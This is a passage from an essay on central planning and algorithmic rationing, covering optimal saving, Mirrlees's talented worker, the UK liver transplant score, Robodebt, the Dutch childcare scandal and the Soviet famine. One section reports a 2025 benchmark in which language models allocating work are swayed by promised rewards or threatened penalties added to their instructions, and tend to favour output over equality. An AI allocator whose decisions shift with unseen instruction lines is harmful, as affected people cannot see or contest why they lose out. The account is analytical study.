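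These are long-run figures, and the transition to them is harder. Suppose a country has lived under the 3 per cent plan for a long time and the planner switches to zero, changing only one number in a formula that few citizens would ever read. When the model is solved year by year with an α of 0.6, the saving share jumps to about 66 per cent and then drifts down to 60. Consumption immediately falls by about 41 per cent. It takes roughly 36 years to catch up with where it would have been under the old plan, and in the end it is about 18 per cent higher. Someone who was 50 at the switch would have to live to 86 to see any benefit.

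The problem dates from the start of the theory, when Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, asked how much a nation should save in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). He refused to give future well-being less weight than present well-being, a practice he called "ethically indefensible". Under his rule, the amount saved, multiplied by the value of one more pound of spending, should equal the gap between people's present well-being and the highest level they could ever reach, which he called Bliss.

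Ramsey illustrated his saving rule with a family on £500 a year. On his invented scale, Bliss is 8 points and spending £200 a year gives 3, which leaves a gap of 5. At that level, one more pound is worth about a sixtieth of a point. Multiplying the £300 saved by a sixtieth gives 5, which matches the gap, so the family should save £300 and live on £200. Ramsey admitted that this was far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. He also left out how consumption is shared between people, so a planner could use his rule to decide how much the nation should give up, but not which households should do it.

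The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), by the economist Partha Dasgupta, calculates optimal saving rates from values that well-known climate economists have used. In a simplified economy where investment always returns 5 per cent a year, William Nordhaus's values imply saving 40 per cent of output, William Cline's 67 per cent and Nicholas Stern's 98 per cent. Stern's figure holds no matter how poor the country is, and it follows from a discount rate of only 0.1 per cent, which many philosophers would call fair. None of the three recommended these saving rates, since they chose their values for much more detailed models of climate change. But Dasgupta's exercise shows how a planner might end up demanding extreme saving by entering respectable values into a solver.

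Economists still disagree about what the discount rate should be. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, argue that the only good reason to count later lives for less is that humanity may die out before they begin. At a rate of 2 per cent, a life starting 35 years from now counts for half as much as an identical life starting today, which they see as discrimination by date of birth. Kenneth Arrow, whose views they discuss, accepted the appeal of treating all generations alike. But he also thought it wrong to demand extremely high saving from any one generation, and concluded that equal treatment had to give way. In a related point in support of discounting, Dasgupta argues that an undiscounted plan already favours people born later because investment earns a return.

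A planner could also keep the discount rate at zero and give more weight to inequality. The general version of Econ-ARK's formula multiplies g in the denominator by a number that measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With the logarithm, that number is 1. If the planner sets it at 2, the long-run saving share under a zero discount rate falls from 60 to 47 per cent, because the planner now sees less benefit in taking from today's poorer people to help tomorrow's richer ones. This improvement comes from a different choice of values. But the people who go without can't tell from the size of their ration which values the planner chose, and a government that wants heavy industry quickly, as the Soviet government did, can always claim to be acting for future generations.

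### The talented worker

The economist James Mirrlees found that a perfectly fair planner would treat capable people badly, even though the plan depends on them. His paper *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation* (1971) is mostly about taxes, but it also covers what a government could achieve if it knew everybody's ability and could direct their labour accordingly.

Two people are enough to show it. Ana produces 2 units of goods for each unit of work, and Ben produces 1. They have the same tastes. Each person's well-being is

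ln c − l²/2

where c is consumption and l is work. Extra consumption matters less the more a person has, and extra work hurts more the longer a person has been at it. Left to themselves in a market without taxes, both would do 1 unit of work. Ana would consume 2 and Ben would consume 1.

Suppose a planner maximizes the sum of the two scores. This utilitarian objective gives Ana and Ben equal weight. They must consume the same amount, because moving a little from whoever has more to whoever has less always raises the total. Each person should work until one more unit of effort lowers well-being as much as the goods it produces raise it. If both consume c, one more unit of goods is worth 1/c, so Ben should do 1/c units of work and Ana, who produces twice as much per unit, should do 2/c. Together they make 1/c + 4/c = 5/c, which has to cover their total consumption of 2c. That gives c² = 2.5,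 so each consumes 1.58, Ben works 0.63 and Ana works 1.26.

Ana does twice as much work as Ben for the same reward. Under the plan, her well-being is −0.34 and Ben's is 0.26. In the market, hers is 0.19. Only comparisons between these scores matter, so a score below zero has no special meaning. Mirrlees called it an interesting curiosity that more skilled people end up worse off than less skilled ones. He added that this can't happen under an income tax, because the government sees only what people earn.

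If Ana produces only 0.63 units, the planner will mistake her for a second Ben. She would need just 0.32 units of effort and would still receive 1.58, for a score of 0.41. A planner who can't see ability therefore has to offer Ana a deal at least as good as pretending to be Ben. The last column of the table shows the best plan that meets this condition.

| | Market | Planner who knows ability | Planner who sees only output |
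|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's consumption | 2.00 | 1.58 | 1.83 |
| Ana's work | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.09 |
| Ana's well-being | 0.19 | −0.34 | 0.01 |
| Ben's consumption | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.08 |
| Ben's work | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Ben's well-being | −0.50 | 0.26 | −0.19 |

When a planner can't tell how productive each person is, more productive people benefit and less productive people are worse off. The harm to the less productive is the best argument for a planner that knows more. In one of Mirrlees's numerical examples, a person who does no work consumes 0.03 units under the best possible income tax and 0.19 under a planner with full knowledge. That planner would also excuse the least productive 4.5 per cent of people from work altogether. Someone with a severe disability might reasonably prefer to live in that society.

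Mirrlees wanted governments to get closer to it. He suggested a tax that depends on hours worked as well as income, and he thought an IQ test might serve as a rough measure of skill. He hoped this would offset the "unmerited favours" that some people get from their genes and families. He knew people would try to cheat. A planner with everyone's school results, medical records and working speed would be much harder to fool than an IQ test. If its data are perfect, as assumed, nobody can fool it at all, so it can use Ana's talent without her agreement.

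The result depends on the formula, which assumes that Ana and Ben have identical tastes and that Ana gets no pleasure from being good at her job. Mirrlees himself thought that many highly skilled people find their work attractive. The planner also needs some way to compel Ana, because knowing what she can do won't make her do it. But the planner in this example need not be unkind, since it counts Ana's well-being exactly as much as Ben's.

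### When the measure stands in for the thing

So far the planner has been scoring something that matters to people, but usually a planner has to score a proxy, like the tonnage of steel tubes in Said's account. Perfect data would fix that case, since the planner could order each type of tube separately. It wouldn't help when people want things nobody can measure, such as a nurse's kindness or the pleasantness of a meal.

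The first linear programming problem Shalizi encountered was to find the lightest diet that would give astronauts all their nutrients. That is sensible for a short trip into space. A planner who fed a country the same way would meet every nutritional target, but people would probably hate the food.

More efficient planning can leave people worse off when the planner's measure omits something they need. Suppose a builder has 10 units of money to divide between floor space and sound insulation, and residents' satisfaction is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts. Spending 5 on each is best and gives a satisfaction of 4.47. But the planner scores only floor space, because it is easy to measure. A perfect optimiser therefore spends all 10 on space, which gives 3.16. A less efficient planner, whose builders don't follow orders closely, ends up spending 7 on space and 3 on insulation,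 which gives 4.38.

The planner can add insulation to the formula once people complain, but the formula will then be missing something else, perhaps daylight or the distance to a school. Each correction depends on residents having a way to complain and a planner who listens. Shalizi thinks any plan needs a systematic channel for complaints, even a plan that everybody agreed to in advance, because people are often wrong about what they will want. Open shops would provide one for consumer goods, but it is less obvious what would provide one for hospital wards or the pace of work.

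### Guarantees, equal weights and rights

Defenders of planning have answers to all these problems, and some are good. The grain example is the easiest to answer, because a guaranteed minimum ration would prevent hunger in region B with only a modest loss elsewhere, and a decent planner would include it from the start. But the guarantee can't create grain in a bad year, and it covers only the needs somebody thought to list, so a person who needs a special diet may starve on the standard ration. It also doesn't help Ana, who has enough to eat but needs protection from overwork.

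Another answer is to score people instead of goods and give each person equal weight. If the planner in the grain example maximized the sum of the logarithms of the two rations instead of total output, each region would get 50 tonnes in a normal year and 35 in a bad one. Output in the normal year would be 250, a little less than with the guarantee, and nobody would go hungry. But equal weights caused the trouble in the other examples. Ana works twice as hard as Ben because her well-being counts the same as his and her effort produces more. People alive today give up most of their income because they count the same as people who aren't born yet, and what they save goes on producing for a long time. A planner who treats everyone equally will still put the burden on the people whose sacrifices benefit others most.

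The planner could instead try to make the worst-off person as well off as possible. Ana and Ben would then both score about −0.07. Ana would consume more than Ben, 1.77 against 1.27, to make up for working harder. She would still score lower than she did in the market, though it is debatable whether she had a right to the advantage her talent gave her there. This rule works less well across generations. If later generations will be richer, the worst-off people are the ones alive now, so a planner who follows the rule strictly should never ask them to save for their descendants, and a poor country would stay poor.

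The remaining option is to give people rights, which are constraints the planner may not break whatever the score. Suppose the law bars the planner from requiring anyone to do more than 1 unit of work. The best plan then gives both people 1.37 units of consumption, with Ana working 1 and Ben 0.73. Ana's well-being rises from −0.34 to −0.19, and Ben's falls from 0.26 to 0.04. Ana's is still well below her well-being under the market because the planner shares out most of what she makes. If the law also protects her earnings, the planner can't redistribute anything, and both return to their market outcomes, with Ben at −0.50.

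Stronger rights protect people more from the plan, but rights strong enough to shield Ana completely would harm Ben and leave the planner with hardly anything to plan. How strong to make these rights is again a matter of values, so a solver can't determine it. Rights to receive things, like the guaranteed grain, can also conflict with one another. If every region has a right to 40 tonnes and there are only 70 tonnes, the planner has to violate somebody's right.

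### Adding up separate lives

All of these examples rely on adding one person's gains to another person's losses. The American political philosopher John Rawls thought utilitarians were wrong to do this. One person can reasonably accept pain now for a larger benefit later, for instance by going to the dentist. Utilitarians extend that reasoning to a whole society, as though everyone in it were one person. But when one person suffers so that another can gain, the sufferer doesn't get the benefit. Richard Yetter Chappell's *Value Receptacles* quotes Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

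Robert Nozick turned this into an argument for rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He says there is "no social entity with a good that undergoes some sacrifice" (quoted in Essential Scholars, 2022), only different individuals with their own lives. Using one of them for the benefit of the others is still using that person, even if the result is called a social gain. A group also has no more right to do this than any of its members has. If Ben may not force Ana to work for him, a committee that includes Ben may not force her either.

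Nozick concluded that rights are "side constraints", meaning limits on what anyone may do rather than goods to add to the total. A planning program that subtracts points for each violation of rights will still choose plans that violate them whenever the gain is large enough, just as a small penalty for hunger lets region B starve. Side constraints exclude those plans from consideration, however large the gain. Econlib's *Rights, Restrictions, and Reality* traces the idea partly to the thought that nobody can by nature have a claim to own another person. This fits Ana's case closely, because a planner who knows her ability and directs her labour treats it as state property.

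This argument can also rule out state help for Ben. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick thought that the only legitimate state is one that does no more than protect rights to life, liberty, property and contract. Such a state couldn't run a central plan or a welfare system. Rawls began from the same objection but favoured arranging society for the benefit of the worst off. *The Separateness of Persons and Liberal Theory* attributes this difference to a disagreement about which features of a person matter morally. By itself, the objection therefore shows only that a higher total isn't enough to justify what happens to Ana, and doesn't settle how much planning is acceptable.

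Utilitarians have replied in several ways. The philosopher R. M. Hare, quoted in the blog post *Sacrifice and separate persons* (2005), said that caring equally about everyone is the same as giving equal weight to everyone's interests. On Hare's view, the planner treats Ana and Ben as different people and favours neither. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, point out that the objection may defeat only one of several arguments for utilitarianism, the one that compares society to a single person. Chappell also thinks that a utilitarian can value each person separately, and so can believe that Ana's loss is real and that Ben's gain doesn't cancel it, while still thinking that the planner made the right choice.

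I find the utilitarian case most persuasive in the version Chichilnisky and colleagues use, which follows the economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi. In it, people choose a plan without knowing who they will be, with an equal chance of being each person. Someone with an equal chance of being Ana or Ben can expect a score of −0.15 in the market and −0.04 under the planner who knows everyone's ability, so they would choose the planner. Ana herself might have chosen the plan that is so hard on her if she hadn't known who she would be.

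The argument's weak point is that Ana knows who she is and never took part in such a lottery, yet the planner expects her to accept its result. Rawls used a similar thought experiment and expected people to be more cautious, because each person lives only one of the possible lives. A cautious chooser would take the plan that leaves both people at −0.07 over a gamble between 0.26 and −0.34. The two averages are close, so a little caution is enough to change the choice.

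The bad harvest is a harder case for everyone. Nozick's constraints limit what anyone may do to region B, but a planner who already holds all 70 tonnes can't respect both regions by doing nothing, because grain left in the store feeds no one. However the planner divides the grain, some people will go short so that others can eat. Hospitals with fewer donor organs than patients already face this problem, and they have had to write down rules for who gets an organ.

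## What do algorithms that already ration scarce goods do to people?

According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Liver Transplantation Report*, 781 people were on the UK waiting list for a liver on 31 March 2025. Until 2018 a donated liver usually went to the transplant centre serving the donor's area, where doctors gave it to the patient who seemed to need it most. Since 20 March 2018 a computer has ranked patients nationwide for most livers from brain-dead donors. This is a very small planned economy, in which one authority allocates one scarce good by formula and nobody can lawfully buy it elsewhere.

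### The liver score

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out the order in which patients are offered a liver. The most urgent patients come first, followed by a few small groups, such as patients with a rare childhood liver cancer. If nobody in those groups takes the liver, a random draw sends it to one of two lists. One time in ten it goes to people with certain complications, in order of waiting time. Otherwise it goes to the main list, and a program calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for every patient whose weight is within 20 kilograms of the donor's.

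The score is the program's estimate of how long the patient would live with this particular liver, minus its estimate of how long the patient would live without a transplant. The program uses 16 facts about the patient, such as age and blood results, and six about the donor. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, and the hospital has 45 minutes to answer.

A score like this favours older patients, even though the young have the most years to gain, because the program counts only the next five years. Suppose an older patient would live six months without a transplant and ten years with one, while a younger patient would live three years without and 35 with. A transplant would add 9.5 years to the older patient's life and 32 to the younger patient's. Over the five years the program counts, the gains are 4.5 years and 2 years, so the older patient gets the liver.

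Researchers ran the formula on the records of about 1,800 patients assessed in Edinburgh. The older and younger groups were equally ill by three standard measures, but their median results were very different.

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with one | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

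About 85 per cent of patients live at least five years after a liver transplant, so predicted survival with one barely differs between the groups. Nearly all of the gap in scores comes from the prediction of how soon people would die without a new liver. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that a score meant to measure benefit therefore mostly measures need. The designers used five-year survival as a proxy for lifetime survival because, they report, data for longer periods weren't readily available.

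Over a longer window, some young patients would still rank below older ones. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares people who had transplants with people who didn't over more than twelve years. Patients under 30 gained 4.9 years, those aged 30 to 49 gained 6.4, those aged 50 to 69 gained 6.3, and those over 70 gained 3.7. These figures are rough because the people who had transplants probably differed in other ways from those who didn't, but they suggest that much of the older patients' advantage comes from the short window.

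### Who noticed, and what changed

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned the designers through official channels that a five-year cap would undercount what younger people stood to gain. Narayanan and colleagues found no clear reason why the designers kept the cap.

The wider public heard about the liver score through Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, who learned by accident that it would decide whether she got a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues retell her story from a *Financial Times* investigation of November 2023. Her liver doctors knew little about the score, and health service staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand it. Her doctors couldn't override it and she couldn't appeal. She eventually found a web calculator, built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, that showed her how the score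 treated people her age. A national panel hears appeals from patients who want to join the list, and it approved 128 of the 149 in one review, but it had no say over anyone's place in the queue.

NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 by other routes. So the score did not exclude young people, but younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than those over 60, according to TechInformed, which cites a BBC report. agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times* says younger patients have always waited longer, so some of that gap predates the formula.

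The score also contained a mistake. Changing a patient's record from "no cancer" to "cancer", and nothing else, raised their predicted survival without a transplant. The designers had built separate models for patients with and without cancer from different data, so nobody could see the problem by reading either model alone. For about three years, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, used the episode to argue for formulas that patients and clinicians can follow.

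The agency corrected the cancer error in October 2022, four and a half years after launch. The designers intended the five-year horizon, and it has lasted longer. In March 2025 the British Liver Trust invited patients to contribute to an official review (*Your voice matters*, 2025). Patient charities, in PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), asked the reviewers to reconsider the weight given to age and to publish the calculation in a form the public could understand. PSC Support represents people with a liver disease that doctors usually diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties.

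The draft review agreed with much of this. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, the draft recommended that the scheme stop using age as an unadjusted variable, take quality of life into account, let patients appeal, and give them a tool to calculate their own scores. PSC Support was also alarmed to read that some changes the scheme's own advisers had agreed on were still waiting after more than five years. In December 2025, ten years after the first warning, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that work to implement it would begin. Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the critical letter about the cancer error, is one of the two people in charge of that work.

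### The case for the formula

The scheme's designers can answer that it saved lives. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues compared registry data from before and after the change. In the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, patients survived longer after joining it, and survival after the operation did not get worse. The formula also evened out death rates between age groups. If older patients die sooner at the same level of illness, a doctor could reasonably defend sending livers to them first, because it prevents deaths that would otherwise happen this year.

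The advantage looks smaller over a longer period. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the score, because the country moved to a single national list on the same day. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the national list, or a better measure of need, explains the improvement. An American simulation gives some support to that view. David Goldberg had campaigned for the US to rank patients by benefit instead of severity of illness, but his own models showed a negligible gain in survival and possibly fewer transplants, according to the University of Miami Miller School of Medicine's *Liver Transplants*.

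Pooling can also leave some people worse off. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) models regions that merge their waiting lists. Merging reduces waste, because an organ that suits nobody nearby may suit somebody further away. But if the merged list treats all patients equally, it can take so many organs from regions with plentiful donors that their own patients fare worse than before. Okada proposes adjusting the priorities so that no region loses by joining, much like guaranteeing region B its 40 tonnes of grain.

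Adjusting a formula doesn't always work, though. A revised American score for ranking patients waiting for a liver at first brought women more offers and more transplants, but HCPLive (2026) reports that the gain later disappeared. Surgeons often decline livers that are too big for the patient, so smaller patients, who are more often women, keep waiting whatever their score.

In the most recent British case, children ranked behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or older. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that urgently ill children waited up to five times as long as urgently ill adults. Children's heart specialists and families complained, and members of parliament raised the issue in debates on a health bill in late November 2026. On 2 December NHS Blood and Transplant announced that many children would go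 to the top of the list from the following week, which it expects to increase child heart transplants by a third. The long waits came from the rule itself, not a malfunction. The new rule will also have losers, because some hearts that would have gone to adults will go to teenagers.

### Home care, debts and childcare

Governments also use formulas to decide who gets public money or care. These cases are worse than the liver scheme, partly because some of the agencies were trying to save money.

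In January 2016 the US state of Arkansas changed how it allotted home care to disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Nurses had previously decided each person's hours, up to 56 a week. Under the new system an assessor filled in a questionnaire and a program put each person into a group with a fixed number of hours. The state had a fair argument for the change, because nurses could give similar people different amounts of care. But Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

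The details came out only after lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas sued. The software company had left out a condition related to diabetes and had coded cerebral palsy wrongly, and these errors cut the care hours of hundreds of people. The assessment questions also caused harm. One assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems because the foot was missing, and that answer counted towards fewer hours. In May 2018, more than two years after the change, a state judge ordered Arkansas to stop using the system. The order was based on the state's failure to give the public proper notice of the new rule, not on whether the hours were enough to live on.

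Australia's scheme, which the press named Robodebt, produced false debts without any coding error. Welfare payments there depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office held only yearly totals. The program divided the yearly total by 26 and used the result as the person's income for every fortnight. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income for the second half, the program would calculate an income of A$1,000 a fortnight and record A$13,000 as undeclared. The agency then sent a demand for repayment, which the recipient had to disprove with payslips that might be years old.

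Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income across fortnights. The calculations were correct but assumed a steady income, and many people who need benefits have irregular work. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was probably unlawful, but the automated scheme ran from 2016 until late 2019, when the government conceded a case in the Federal Court. The court later found that the scheme had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, condemned the scheme and examined how officials had kept it going despite the legal advice.

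In the Netherlands, the tax authority accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. A risk model helped choose which claims to check, and not having Dutch nationality could raise a family's risk score. Officials then applied a strict reading of the law, under which a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could oblige a family to repay a full year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. Families lost homes and jobs.

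The country's highest administrative court accepted the strict reading for years, until 2019. Two persistent members of parliament and reporters from *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws did more than the court to expose the affair. After a parliamentary inquiry, the government resigned in January 2021. The harm came mostly from a harsh rule applied as written, and a discriminatory model helped determine who suffered from it.

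An American pilot called WISeR will test another design choice, which is how to pay the companies that run the algorithm. The agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance for older people, announced the six-year pilot in June 2025, and it is due to start in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to review requests for certain treatments and receive a share of what Medicare saves on care it considers wasteful. A clinician must make any final decision to refuse, and the agency adjusts the payments for quality. Those safeguards may be enough, but the basic payment rises with refusals, so a company seeking to maximize profit has a reason to refuse treatments whose value is merely doubtful.

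### Language models as allocators

In principle, somebody could look up the formula each of these systems uses. A language model asked to allocate goods has no such formula, and its choices depend on its training and instructions. Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026) reported in September that AI and doctors give different answers about who should get a transplant.

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models, each as the sole allocator of work in a small community. The 12 recipients were smaller language models of varying ability, and the jobs were maths problems and factual questions. The jobs came in 63 sequences of 50, arranged so that the same recipients were usually the best at them. Sharing the jobs out would therefore produce fewer correct answers than giving them all to the strongest few.

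Shi and colleagues measured output as correct answers per unit of cost, and equality as one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. An equality score of 1 means everybody got the same number of jobs, and a score near 0 means one recipient got nearly all of them. The researchers multiplied output by equality to get a combined score. They also tried simple rules that need no intelligence.

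| Allocator | Equality | Output | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest jobs | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: the best performers so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the top model | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High, the bottom model | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Two simple rules beat all 20 models, and random choice beat 15 of them. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models strongly favour output over equality. Every model did share the work less equally than random choice would have, but none scored above 70 for output, against 122 for the rule based only on performance. The models therefore gave up a lot of equality and gained little output in return. One reason is that several highly rated models relied on the ability ratings they received at the start, even when the results contradicted them.

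The allocations were also easy to shift. Shi and colleagues added either a promise of rewards for equal sharing or a threat of penalties for unequal sharing to the instructions of ten models. Each raised equality by 0.08 on average. Output fell by 7.3 with the promise and 6.3 with the threat. Appeals to evidence or to fairness as a value had less than half the effect. Limiting the models to a one-sentence explanation reduced equality, with DeepSeek-V3's figure falling from 0.59 to 0.45. If a model like this handed out real jobs, a sentence in its instructions could change who got them, and the people affected would probably never see that sentence.

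The experiment is weaker evidence of how a model would treat human beings. Nobody in it goes hungry, and it counts more work as more welfare, whereas Ana's trouble was that she had too much work. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may choose differently. Their poor performance against simple rules is the more useful result, because a planner can easily run the same comparison before trusting any model with the job.

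### From one queue to a whole economy

Allocating organs is a harsh test of planning in one respect, because doctors can't manufacture livers and every rule for sharing them leaves somebody out. A planner of a whole economy could respond to a shortage of home care by training more carers, and a competent one often would. Defenders of planning can fairly object that these cases involve scarcity, which good planning is supposed to reduce.

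The cases are also a biased sample, because patients, lawyers or reporters uncovered them, and formulas that work well seldom make the news. They are good evidence of how harm happens, but not of how often.

Using algorithms to run a whole economy would be more dangerous in other respects. An Australian who received a false debt notice might still have had wages, savings or a relative with a job, none of which the welfare agency controlled. Under a full central plan, someone could lose their job, ration and flat at once because of a single wrong entry. Decisions would also be harder to check. Meredith could investigate the liver score because it was one formula with 22 inputs and an outsider had built a calculator for it. A national plan has millions of variables, and a person's ration would depend on nearly all of them.

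The corrections also came from people the agencies did not control. Better software would have caught the cancer error and the miscoded cerebral palsy, but it would not have changed the five-year horizon, the averaged incomes or the place of children in the heart queue, because there the programs were doing what officials had asked. It took patients, courts, reporters and members of parliament to change those rules, and even with all of them free to act, it took from two years to more than ten, which is too long for someone on a short ration. None of these agencies controlled a country's food, but the governments of the Soviet Union and Mao's China did, and both countries had famines.

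## Did bad calculation or political choice cause the famines of planned economies?

*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) reports that about seventy million people died of famine in the twentieth century, over 60 per cent of them in economies without markets. The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 was the deadliest, followed by the Soviet famine of 1932 to 1933. These two famines are the closest historical test of whether better computation would have saved lives. A competent planner with accurate data would probably have fed people if the cause was miscalculation or false reports, but if planners wanted the grain for something else or wanted to punish the people who grew it, a better computer would only have helped them do so.

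Soviet planners set targets for each province's grain harvest and for the state's share of it. They meant to leave villagers enough food to work productively and sent the rest to cities, exports and reserves. China modelled its own grain procurement system on this one in the 1950s.

### The Soviet harvest of 1932

Estimates of the Soviet death toll in the 1932-33 famine run from 5 million to 10.8 million, with 7 million cited most often. *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) reports estimates of 2.6 to 3.9 million deaths in Ukraine, where people call the famine the Holodomor, meaning death by starvation. Another 1 to 1.5 million people died in Kazakhstan, most of them ethnic Kazakhs. The statistical work leaves Kazakhstan out because no reliable yearly records survive.

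The trouble began with collectivisation. From late 1929 the state forced peasants to give up their farms and join collective ones, and exiled about two million who resisted. Peasants who were about to lose their animals ate them or stopped looking after them, and by 1932 the country had lost about 40 per cent of its horses and cattle. The 1931 harvest was poor. News of starvation reached Moscow, but the government did not lower procurement, so hungry villagers ate the seed they needed for 1932.

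| Ukraine | Harvest (million tonnes) | State procurement (million tonnes) | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 23.2 | 7.7 | 33% |
| 1931 | 16.8 | 7.3 | 43% |
| 1932 | 9.1 | 4.2 | 46% |

The state took less grain each year, but a larger share of the harvest. After the 1932 harvest, rural Ukrainians had about half a kilogram of grain per person per day, roughly a third less than the 0.78 kilograms in the official Soviet guidelines. If the state had taken nothing, they would have had 1 kilogram. Sharing the harvest among everyone in Ukraine, including city residents, would still have given each person 0.79 kilograms.

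That is a thin margin, because it also had to cover the next year's seed and storage losses. But the guidelines allowed for hard physical work, so they were well above what people need to survive. The other republics had about 1 kilogram per person without any Ukrainian grain, while the government's aid to Ukraine in 1932 came to about 15 grams per person per day. A planner who wanted to keep everyone alive could have worked out how to do it with simple arithmetic.

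### Weather, error or hostility

Some historians think the high death toll in Ukraine was unintended. The economic historians R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft argue that Ukraine suffered most because it was a major grain region and had bad weather, not because Moscow was hostile to Ukrainians. Mark Tauger also stresses environmental causes. Nobody has found a document in which Stalin orders a famine for Ukraine, and some parts of Russia suffered just as badly. Bolshevik ideology also held that all nationalities were equal.

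Markevich, Naumenko and colleagues found in *The Soviet Great Famine, 1931–33* that bad weather was not an important contributor to the famine. According to Broadstreet's *Stalin's Famine*, a 2021 paper by Naumenko showed that weather does not predict how far harvests fell within Ukraine. Among districts with similar land and weather, those where the state had pushed collectivisation further had more deaths.

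Testing for hostility toward Ukrainians was harder because the records don't give deaths by nationality. Markevich and colleagues instead took the share of Ukrainians in 19 provinces of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus from the 1926 census, and compared provinces with similar harvests. In the famine, a province populated entirely by Ukrainians would have lost about 51 more people per 1,000 than a province with none. The size of a province's harvest did not predict its death rate, whereas famines in market economies tend to be worst where people grow the least food.

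The pattern also holds for Ukrainians in Russia and Belarus, and for districts within a single province, but not for other minorities. It was also absent from the 1892 famine under the tsars, so it is hard to attribute to some lasting feature of Ukrainian villages or their soil.

From these comparisons, Markevich and colleagues calculate that if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as their neighbours, famine deaths would have been 92 per cent lower in Ukraine and 77 per cent lower across the three republics. About half of the effect came through grain procurement. Other things being equal, the state took 18 percentage points more of the harvest from an entirely Ukrainian province than from one without Ukrainians. The rest may have come from the seizure of potatoes and other food, the lack of relief, and an order of January 1933 that closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus to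 stop peasants from leaving.

These estimates come from a small number of provinces, and a province's ethnic make-up is only indirect evidence of who died there. Another factor could explain the pattern, but it would have to be one that mattered under the Bolsheviks and not under the tsars. The state was not blameless for the other deaths, because it was also taking grain from hungry Russian villages.

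The plan was biased against Ukrainians from the start. Under the targets that planners published in 1928, an entirely Ukrainian area would keep 0.275 kilograms less grain per person per day than an area with no Ukrainians and the same production target, a gap of about a third of the official food requirement. If harvests had been as large as the planners hoped, Ukrainians would have been worse off than their neighbours but still fed. The real harvests were far smaller, and the areas that the plan already treated worst bore most of the shortage, much as region B did.

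### Did Stalin know?

Acemoglu claims in Project Syndicate that Stalin did not lack information. The evidence mostly supports this, at least for the months that mattered, though Stalin's numbers were probably worse than Acemoglu implies. The government exaggerated official harvest figures to advertise its success. Better figures existed in a candid evaluation of the First Five-Year Plan that Gosplan, the state planning agency, wrote only for the highest officials. Markevich and colleagues used it to reconstruct the true harvests. But a review of the whole plan is weak evidence of what Stalin knew in the autumn of 1932.

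Stalin cut the initial procurement targets, which shows that he knew the harvest was poor. He also sent two of his closest deputies, Vyacheslav Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich, to Ukraine and the North Caucasus to collect what was still due. In August 1932 he had written to Kaganovich that party committees in about fifty Ukrainian districts opposed the quotas, and that the government "could lose Ukraine". He treated the reports as evidence of disloyalty. In December the Politburo, the party's top committee, accused Ukrainian nationalists of sabotaging procurement. Officials seized food other than grain from villages that missed their targets and stopped deliveries of goods to them. In May 1933, while people were still dying in great numbers, Stalin complained to the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov that the peasants were waging a "silent war" against the state.

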